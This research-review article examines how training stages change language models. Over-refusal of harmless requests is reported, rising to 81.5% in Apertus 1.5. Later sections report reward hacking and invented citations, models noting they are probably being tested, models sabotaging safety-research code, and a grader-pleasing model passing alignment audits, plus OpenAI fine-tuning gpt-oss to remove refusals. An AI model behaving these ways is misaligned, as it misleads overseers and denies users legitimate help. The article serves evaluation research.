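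Training also stops well short of the optimum. After 450 steps, Yue and colleagues' model solved only 42.5% of its own training problems on a single attempt. Like many developers now, they had left out the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, the single-attempt score stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range of answers.

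Many RL methods limit the size of each update by clipping it instead of using a KL penalty. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping keeps a model close to its reference much as the penalty would. Their proof assumes that clipping limits the distance from the reference model. In the version Yue and colleagues describe, clipping limits the distance from the model just before the update, so small changes can add up over hundreds of steps.

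Even if training did reach the optimum, outsiders would seldom have the numbers they need to apply the formula. NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1, for example, describes the rewards but doesn't give the strength of the KL penalty. The formula also applies only to the prompts the model trained on, so measuring how far the gains carry over to new questions requires testing the finished model.

The formula also works in reverse. Oh and colleagues use the ratio of the probabilities that a model gives an action before and after RL to score how much that action helps with a task. This lets them look for the step at which an AI agent went wrong without training a separate model to judge the agent's steps. The method requires both checkpoints, and they note that most developers do not release intermediate ones, so they could only use pairs that were already public.

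### The argument that RL adds something new

The opposing papers that Zhang and colleagues cite include *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which claims in its title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". Yue and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they trained for longer, but they left open whether much more training could eventually make a model surpass its base model.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving small steps the model can already do, until it can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten in about 1 attempt in 1,000. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 60% of attempts. RL has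 only made existing steps more reliable, but most users would say the model has learned to solve the problem.

A claim that the base model could have produced the answer also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* offers a usable test, which checks whether problems that the base model failed become solvable after RL when both models get the same large number of attempts.

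Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the effect of RL depends on the training that came before it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained each one further in several ways. When they applied RL directly to a checkpoint, the model solved more of the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K, both in a single attempt and at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the single-attempt score from about 2% to 18%. When they applied SFT first, RL raised the single-attempt score but slightly lowered pass@32.

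Bansal and colleagues take the rise in pass@32 as evidence against the view that RL only improves reliability. But 32 attempts may be too few to settle this, since the RL model in Zhang and colleagues' results stayed ahead until at least 128 attempts before losing its lead. Bansal and colleagues also showed the base checkpoints eight solved examples and the trained models none, so the two scores come from different prompts. Their comparison of RL with and without SFT is more convincing because they tested both on the same problems with the same k. That comparison also matters for partial releases, because a checkpoint released without its RL stage has often been through SFT, as Alpamayo 1 had.

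In their results, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. Pass@k can therefore help rank checkpoints by how well they will do after the same RL training. Predicting an actual score is harder. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining data made the gain from RL on MATH much larger. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised the scores before and after RL but not the gain. An evaluator who predicted a score using the gain from a model with different pretraining data could be far off.

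Chance also strongly affects results for very early checkpoints. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a February blog post on the project, reports that for checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs improved the model considerably and others hardly at all, although they differed only in their random seed. Bansal and colleagues ran four seeds for these checkpoints and reported the best. The problem disappeared after about 10 billion tokens, so it should matter less for the fully pretrained models that companies usually release.

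### Sampling as a substitute for the missing stage

If RL mainly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, making probable answers much more probable. This is a special case of the formula for ideal RL, in which the reward is the log of the answer's probability under the base model and β is 1/3. Power sampling needs no answer key, but it can help only if the model's more probable answers also tend to be correct.

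Lowering the sampling temperature is a simpler way to favour probable text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, and those two share an opening that the first does not. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent picks the first answer's opening only 16% of the time, because the shared opening has a higher total probability of 60%. Power sampling picks the first answer's opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete answer.

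Nobody can list every possible answer and its probability, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program generates part of an answer, goes back to a random point, regenerates everything after it, and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It does this ten times for every block of 192 tokens. They compared the method with GRPO, which they had used to train the same models on mathematics.

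| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (coding) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (coding) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 86% to 87% of the gain from RL in the two Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone recovered more than half, so an evaluator who tests a released checkpoint only at its default temperature may underestimate it badly. On coding, power sampling beat the RL models, but their RL training was on mathematics, which made Phi-3.5-mini worse at coding. The finished model can therefore score lower than the earlier checkpoint, especially in a subject that the RL stage didn't cover.

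Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from the same method. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL in three models. Their starting point explains part of the difference, because they measured the gain relative to a base model sampled at a reduced temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's recovery also shrinks, to between 61% and 70%, when measured from the low-temperature scores. The two groups also used different models and RL training, which may explain the rest.

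Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from power sampling on the harder AIME problems. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6%, but always taking the most probable next token did nearly as well, at 13.3%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses got stuck repeating themselves. A base model that solves a problem once in ten attempts usually gives most of its probability to wrong answers, so favouring its most probable answers may make it wrong more consistently.

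Power sampling also takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du estimate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by rewriting answers mainly where the next token is uncertain. Both methods still depend on probable answers being good ones.

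Zhang and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer resources, based on how the RL model begins its responses. The RL model nearly always opened with the word "Alright", while the base model's openings varied. Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL. An outsider could do the same if the developer's online service shows the finished model's reasoning. But copying other habits can lower the score, which fell to 4.5% when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to make the base model write "Wait", as the RL model often does before checking its work.

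To find out where the rest of the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues had the base model write each answer but used the RL model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. They disagreed at about 4% of positions, and using the RL model's choices there recovered 90% of the gain. RL had changed only a small share of the model's choices, but someone with only the base model doesn't know what to change them to. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, 6 points more than the RL model alone. Some of what RL taught the model evidently helps on problems that the RL model can't solve on its own, which its pass@k doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that RL created new lines of reasoning.

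### Where many attempts tell an evaluator little

Evaluators can't compute pass@k for open-ended requests, such as a film recommendation, because there is no correct answer. Karan and Du found that power sampling also scored higher than their RL models on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges how helpful responses are. But the RL models had been trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show whether sampling could replace RL for helpfulness. Pass@k also doesn't predict how RL will change a model's tone or its willingness to refuse.

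Even with an answer key, lucky guesses become a problem at high k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time, though language models don't guess at random. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six. Most of these successes, but not all, were backed by sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in coding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

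Contaminated benchmarks can also inflate the earlier checkpoint's score. Before training their RL model, Zhang and colleagues removed every problem that duplicated one from AIME 2022 or 2023. They could not do the same for Qwen's pretraining data, which may contain old competition problems and their solutions. A base model trained on a solution might reproduce it once in 256 attempts, and the evaluator would count this as reasoning. Bansal and colleagues pretrained their own model partly to control its training data, though this limited them to small models.

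Prediction is hardest for long tasks with tools, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. Yue and colleagues tested only single responses and suggest that RL in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again might produce abilities they did not find. Repeated sampling is also less practical for these tasks. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting a file. An evaluator can avoid this problem by resetting a simulated environment after each attempt, but each attempt may take hundreds of actions.

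The odds of seeing a success are also much lower for a task with many steps than for a single answer. A base model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 30-step task about once in a billion attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the finished model will complete the task 21% of the time. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, it would be a serious mistake to take the base model's total failure as reassurance. Testing each step separately, from a correctly prepared starting point, would at least show the base model's 50% success rate per step, but estimating how far training could raise that rate requires training the checkpoint further.

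## Models published stage by stage: which behaviour changes when

An evaluator has to test a model before and after a training stage to learn how that stage changes its honesty, its tone or the requests it refuses, because repeated sampling can't show these changes. A few developers make such tests possible by publishing a checkpoint after every main stage. An evaluator can then predict the finished model's behaviour from an earlier checkpoint, without using the later ones, and check the prediction against the finished model.

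### What the open families publish

The Allen Institute for AI publishes two of these families. For Tülu 3, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released a checkpoint after SFT, after DPO and after RL with verifiable rewards. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has checkpoints after the same stages but starts from the institute's own base models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six checkpoints of a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch on AMD processors. The Swiss Apertus 1.5 models carry an Apache 2.0 licence, but users must first accept an acceptable-use policy.

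| Family | Size | Published checkpoints, in training order |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B | Base (Meta's Llama 3.1), SFT, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | Base, SFT, DPO, final Instruct model |
| Instella-MoE | 16B | Three from pretraining, SFT, DPO, final Think model |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | Base, SFT, RL, DPO, final model after charter training |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70B | Base, SFT, RL, final model after DPO |

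The last training stage in Tülu 3 is RL, whereas in Apertus 1.5 preference training follows RL. If the developers had withheld the last stage, outsiders would have had a Tülu 3 model without RL and a 70-billion-parameter Apertus model without preference training.

Even a release this complete can combine two training steps in one checkpoint. Instella-MoE's Think model was trained with RL on instruction following and then distilled from several teachers. Liu and colleagues list no checkpoint between the two steps, so comparing the DPO and Think models measures the steps' combined effect.

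### What each stage did to Apertus 1.5

In their technical report, Xu and colleagues tested each post-training checkpoint on the same benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, with the model's optional "thinking" mode switched off. In that mode, the model reasons at length before answering.

| Measure | 8B: SFT | RL | DPO | Charter | 70B: SFT | RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
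| ACPBench (planning) | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 43.2 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 50.2 | 44.2 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval (judged helpfulness) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity, higher is better) | 53.8 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
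| Harmless requests refused | 3.6 | – | – | 81.5 | 2.9 | 24.7 | 67.6 |

DPO raised ACPBench more than RL did, by 6.7 points against 5.1 in the smaller model and 13.9 against 11.4 in the larger one. RL raised IFEval by 5.6 and 7.3 points. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in reasoning and instruction following to RL, which their figures support for IFEval but not for ACPBench. ToxiGen rose more during RL than during preference training (19.5 points against 8.6 in the smaller model, 6.1 against 3.0 in the larger), although they credit preference training with most of the change in safety scores.

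An outsider with only the larger model's RL checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model's planning score by about 14 points if they had assumed that the missing preference stage affected tone and safety but not reasoning. Longer answers may partly explain the difference. RL shortened the larger model's answers on three chat benchmarks from an average of 367 tokens to 253, and a first round of DPO lengthened them to 495. With thinking switched off, a longer answer gives the model more room to work through a problem. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation on ACPBench.

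The effect of RL also depended on the mode. With thinking on, the smaller model's ACPBench score fell from 40.1% to 33.8% after RL, while the larger model's rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. On HumanEval, a coding test, the smaller model scored about 85% at every stage with thinking off. With thinking on, its score fell at every stage, from 51.4% after SFT to 26.2% in the finished model. Both modes used the same weights, so two evaluators who each tested a different mode would have reached different conclusions about what the training had done.

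Comparing stages also requires identical test conditions. With thinking off, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scores 85.5% on HumanEval in Xu and colleagues' stage comparison but 68.8% elsewhere in their report. If both runs used the same weights, the gap of almost 17 points must come from the test set-up. That gap is larger than most of the stage effects in the table.

Xu and colleagues kept six benchmarks out of development and never used them to choose between checkpoints. From SFT to the finished model, the average score on these six rose by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger, compared with 7.7 and 9.0 on the benchmarks used during development. This suggests that scores on the benchmarks a developer works with can overstate how much the stages after SFT help, though the two sets cover different subjects, which may account for some of the difference.

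A training stage can also weaken an ability that the next stage mostly restores. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the smaller base model scored 61.5% with inputs of 128,000 tokens. After SFT on short examples it scored 18.9%, and after a second round of SFT on long ones it scored 59.5%. If the developers had published only the checkpoint between those two rounds, evaluators would have reported, correctly for that release, that the model could hardly use long documents.

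When a behaviour gets worse, the developers compare every post-training checkpoint on the same prompts to find the stage that caused it.

### Refusing harmless requests

The largest change in the table is in refusals. Xu and colleagues measured these on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example. The smaller model refused 3.6% of these requests after SFT and 81.5% in its finished version. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%.

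Most of the increase came with DPO, although RL had already taken the larger model to 24.7%. Xu and colleagues caution that some of the benchmark's requests are reasonable to refuse, so the trend is more informative than the exact rate. Even so, a company that tested only the SFT checkpoint would have expected a model that almost never refuses customers' requests without good reason.

The finished model was cautious, but people could still get it to comply with many harmful requests by rewording them. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% of reworded ones. Neither rate can be inferred from how often it refuses harmless questions.

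### When models start to invent citations

Language models sometimes support an answer with a paper or court case that does not exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training encourages this. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A grader who doesn't look up references may prefer an answer that has several, real or not, and training on those preferences could teach a model to invent references. The competing explanation is that the model doesn't know a suitable reference and produces the most plausible substitute.

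Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before running any model, and fixed a list of 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions are about well-known works, a third are about real works that few people cite, and a third have no correct citation. Naboulsi ran every question on twelve checkpoints, which were the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B.

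Each checkpoint also answered under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The 43,200 responses contained 40,840 citations. A program looked these up in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web access rechecked those the program could not confirm. A response counted as fabricated if any of its citations was invented or didn't support the claim it was attached to, and as honest if it cited nothing.

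For the little-cited works, the estimated share of fabricated responses rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for little-cited works, where inventing a source would be most advantageous.

Most of the rise in fabricated responses happened during SFT. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated response were about 10 times higher after SFT and 17 times higher both after DPO and in the final models. The last stage made no measurable difference. In Tülu 3 that stage rewards answers a program can check, so it may have had little effect on how often the models cite.

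This timing counts against the reward-hacking explanation, because SFT only trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. Rewards could still have had an indirect effect if other models trained on human preferences wrote some of the examples. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

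A response without citations can't contain an invented one, so the base models' low rate doesn't show that they cited carefully. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final version. An evaluator who had only the base model would have seen very little fabrication and might have wrongly concluded that the model was honest.

Asking for citations raised the trained models' estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% under the neutral prompt to 73.7%. The prompt for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains some but not most of the increase. Naboulsi corrected these figures after finding that the database program had wrongly accepted some citations as real. Without the correction, asking for citations raised the rate from 31.7% to 57.2%. Naboulsi checked the automated judgements against labels from only one person, so the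 direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

Asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate in the three original base models. In a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, it raised the rate from 47.8% to 71.7%, more like the behaviour of a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Qwen2.5-72B's pretraining data may have included many examples of instructions and answers, which the label "base model" doesn't rule out. If so, base models from different companies could differ in how much of this behaviour they have already learned.

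### When comfort replaces advice

Preference training had the opposite effect on a different fault. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied replies that comfort users without helping them, which they call goal displacement. In their example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply might recommend claiming unemployment benefit today and working out monthly expenses, while a displaced reply tells the person to take time to process the news and reach out to friends, with few or no practical steps.

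A rater scores a reply from 0 to 3 by mentally deleting every sentence that only offers support and judging what is left. A score of 0 or 1 means the remainder is still a complete answer, 2 means it is noticeably thin, and 3 means almost nothing remains. Ariel and Laban count an average score of 2 or more as displacement.

Ariel and Laban's benchmark has 230 invented scenarios. Some contain a practical obstacle that rules out the obvious answer, such as a missed eligibility deadline, some express distress, and some do both or neither. In scenarios with distress alone, the user wants comfort, so the fault is unwanted problem-solving. They ran all 230 scenarios on the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to find out which training stage matters, and had two language models score the replies.

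| Scenario | Number | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and distress | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Obstacle only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Distress only (unwanted advice) | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |

In the scenarios with both an obstacle and distress, SFT left the rate unchanged and DPO cut it by almost three quarters. About 28 of the 65 scenarios still switched with SFT, roughly 14 in each direction, judging by the p-value that Ariel and Laban report for this comparison. Some of this switching is probably chance, because they sampled the replies with randomness turned on.

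DPO also reduced the rate by 13.8 points in scenarios with neither an obstacle nor distress. Ariel and Laban attribute the earlier failures in these scenarios to incoherent or unconversational replies, which the judges scored as displaced. Clearer writing may therefore explain part of the 38.5-point drop in the first row, though that drop is nearly three times as large as the 13.8-point one. The base model's 91.4% in the last row has a similar cause, since a base model often continues a message about distress instead of replying to it.

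Ariel and Laban also scored about 25 replies from each checkpoint themselves. By their average scores, 24% of the base model's replies, 32% of the SFT model's and 4% of the DPO model's were displaced. The sample is small and deliberately included many suspected failures, so only the direction of the differences is meaningful, but that direction agrees with the language models' scores. They did not test the final OLMo 2 model, so the effect of its last stage on this fault is unknown.

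If the Allen Institute had released only the SFT version of OLMo 2, outsiders would have seen most of the model's tendency to invent citations but would have greatly overestimated how often the later version comforts people instead of helping them. The studies used different sizes of OLMo 2, but in both cases an evaluator who knew only that DPO was missing would not have known which way to adjust the result.

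### Why final weights would not have been enough

Both studies examine how training changed a model, so they need the same model at different points in its training. Without an earlier checkpoint, a researcher would have to compare one company's chat model with another company's base model. These might also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, any of which could affect how often a model invents citations. Naboulsi therefore excluded from the main comparison any models available only through an online service. All of these have been through post-training, so adding more of them would not provide a baseline from before it.

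Comparing a base model with the final one measures the total change in behaviour but doesn't identify which training stage caused it. Ariel and Laban had only these two models for Qwen 2.5 7B. In scenarios with both an obstacle and distress, displacement fell from 46.2% to 12.3%, much as it did in OLMo 2, but they couldn't tell which stage was responsible. The cause is even less clear for OpenAI's models. Across all scenarios with an obstacle, the displacement rate was 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.3% for the later GPT-5.4-mini. The improvement could come from pretraining, any later stage, or a different base model.

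Other questions can be answered with the final weights alone. Naboulsi needed no earlier checkpoint to compare prompts within the trained models, or to train a simple classifier to recognise invented citations from Tülu 3 8B's internal activations. Given one invented and one real citation, the classifier ranked the invented one as more likely to be fake 89% of the time. This shows that the final model's activations contain information about which citations are invented, but not when in training that information appeared.

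### Behaviour that appeared during RL inside laboratories

Developers can save and test checkpoints throughout an RL run, even if they never publish them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported such a measurement from an experimental OpenAI run. They measured evaluation awareness, meaning that the model writes in its chain of thought that it is probably in a test. It rose from 2% to 20.6% over the course of RL.

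An evaluator who ran 100 tests on a checkpoint with a 2% rate would expect two cases and have a 13% chance of seeing none. The same tests on the later checkpoint should produce about 21 cases. Finding no cases before RL therefore doesn't show that the finished model lacks the behaviour, even if the evaluator made no mistakes. Evaluation awareness also makes other results harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

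In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own RL environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. Anthropic had given the models information about the cheats beforehand, so the study shows what RL can cause under those conditions, not how often it happens in ordinary training.

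Naboulsi describes a similar experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who ran RL on 80 environments they had identified as vulnerable to cheating. The resulting model misbehaved in situations very different from those environments, and in 27% of episodes its reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. Yet the model looked about as well aligned as the starting checkpoint in the usual automated audit and in many standard alignment tests.

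That last result shows a limit to what publishing checkpoints can achieve. An outsider with both of Qi and colleagues' checkpoints could have run the standard tests, found no difference and concluded that RL had done no harm. Outsiders also need a test that can detect the change. Tests with false explanations, for example, revealed that Alpamayo's versions differed in how closely they followed their own text.

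### How far small open models can stand in for frontier models

The companies with the most capable models seldom publish their intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders study smaller families. Even within one family, the same training stage can affect two models differently. In Apertus 1.5, RL raised the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 2.9 points and lowered the larger one's by 1.9. DPO improved the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by 0.4 points in the smaller model and 12.4 in the larger. Size may not be the only reason, because Xu and colleagues used different kinds of preference data for the two models. Frontier models differ from both in size, data and training methods, so it is uncertain whether these results apply to them.

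Displacement is also much rarer in frontier models. In scenarios with both an obstacle and distress, Ariel and Laban found it in 33.3% of replies from open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and in 0.9% of replies from the seven models they class as frontier. Their OLMo 2 result shows that preference training can reduce displacement, but not that it did so in the frontier models, which may never have had the fault to the same degree.

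Small models may also respond differently than frontier models to the same kind of instruction. The open models in the citation study almost never declined to answer, even when told that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Naboulsi contrasts this with an experiment by Ren and colleagues (2026) on frontier models, in which allowing models to decline raised the share that did so from zero to 27.3%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and prompts differed, and Naboulsi does not claim that the citation results apply to frontier models.

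The open families are more useful for showing that a stage can cause a change, and for developing a test before a laboratory applies it to its own checkpoints. A result is more convincing when it recurs in several families. The rise in invented citations appeared with both the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 recipes, and displacement fell between the base and final versions of Qwen 2.5 and between OLMo 2's base and DPO checkpoints. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because even if the last stage of a small open model doesn't change some behaviour, a longer RL run with different rewards might still do so.

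Outsiders could use the published checkpoints to repeat some of the laboratories' measurements. They could count how often Apertus 1.5, in thinking mode, mentions being in a test after SFT, after RL and after DPO, or compare Instella-MoE's DPO and Think models in the same way. Xu and colleagues have set up a public platform, Apertus Claritas, for studies of how their models work internally, including those with negative results. A rise in evaluation awareness after RL in one of these families would show that the effect doesn't require a frontier model. Finding no rise wouldn't contradict OpenAI's result, since its run may have used far more training or different tasks.

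## gpt-oss, Inkling and Rufus-Air: estimating the effect of training that a release lacks

When a developer hasn't published the checkpoints from both before and after a training stage, outsiders can train the released weights further and test the result, as NVIDIA's RL scripts allow them to do with Alpamayo. The test measures only that further-trained model, but evaluators usually want to use it to estimate something more, such as how well the developer's own version performs or how dangerous the released weights could become. OpenAI and Thinking Machines used further training to estimate that danger before releasing their own models. A team at Amazon trained the public base model of GLM-4.5-Air and compared the result with the vendor's finished model, which shows how far off an outsider's estimate can be.

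### gpt-oss: a finished model without its base

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both were trained with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, one of the company's best reasoning models at the time, and were also trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI published these finished models without their base models, whereas xAI had published only the base model of Grok-1.

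Outsiders can therefore test the model whose scores OpenAI reports, but they can't measure what post-training changed. The researcher Jack Morris later trained gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web text until it behaved like a base model. More training doesn't restore the parameters that OpenAI's post-training changed, so the result is not the original base model.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how many unsafe requests a model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which anyone can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they retrained it themselves in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI also tracks,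 because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used further RL to remove the model's refusals, then trained versions for greater skill in each field. Refusals dropped to nearly zero with only mild tuning, and the model kept its general abilities. The released model's refusal rate is therefore almost useless for judging a version that a determined user has retrained.

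The imagined seven-figure budget is generous, because training gpt-oss-120b would itself cost a seven-figure sum. According to OpenAI's model card, the training took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in capability to the released one. The difference is probably small, but it may matter when two models have similar scores. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 in their results, but o3 scored higher in the model card, which uses the release version.

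### Results in biology

The comparison models were a version of o3 without refusals and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores are OpenAI's reference points, which it calculated differently from test to test.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
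|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Lower | Level with all three |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |

On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model scored above the experts. Much of that rise must come from knowledge the released model already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. The model remained below the experts at finding errors in published protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

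SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

### Results in cybersecurity

Further training had much less effect in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3. Every model scored 0% without hints in simulated networks that required a chain of steps.

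The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It had also already had extensive RL training on tool use. Most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT on successful solutions and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these added more than four points.

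They estimated what persistence alone could achieve by fitting a curve to the scores for different numbers of attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent repeated attempts are, with α = 1 meaning fully independent. When α is smaller, each new attempt adds less because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If p is 10%, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly succeed, but with α = 0.5 the chance is only 65%.

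Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from this curve, that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program but would risk discovery on a live system. The formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every puzzle. If it can't solve some of them, the true number would be higher, or the model might never reach 75%.

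### What OpenAI concluded

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning.

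Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open models, but not significantly. They had not fine-tuned the three rival models, so their comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to those models. That supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it doesn't show how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms, because the four models might still look alike in this comparison if better training could bring them all to High.

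The answer also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when their developers released them partway through the work. Without those two releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach dangerous levels.

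### What the outside reviewers added

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

Seventeen of these came from METR. In its account of the review, METR (2025) says OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of the six concerned ProtocolQA, because an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and tested every model again. It also added training data closer to the test, explained its assumptions about the attacker, and separated refusals from failures of ability.

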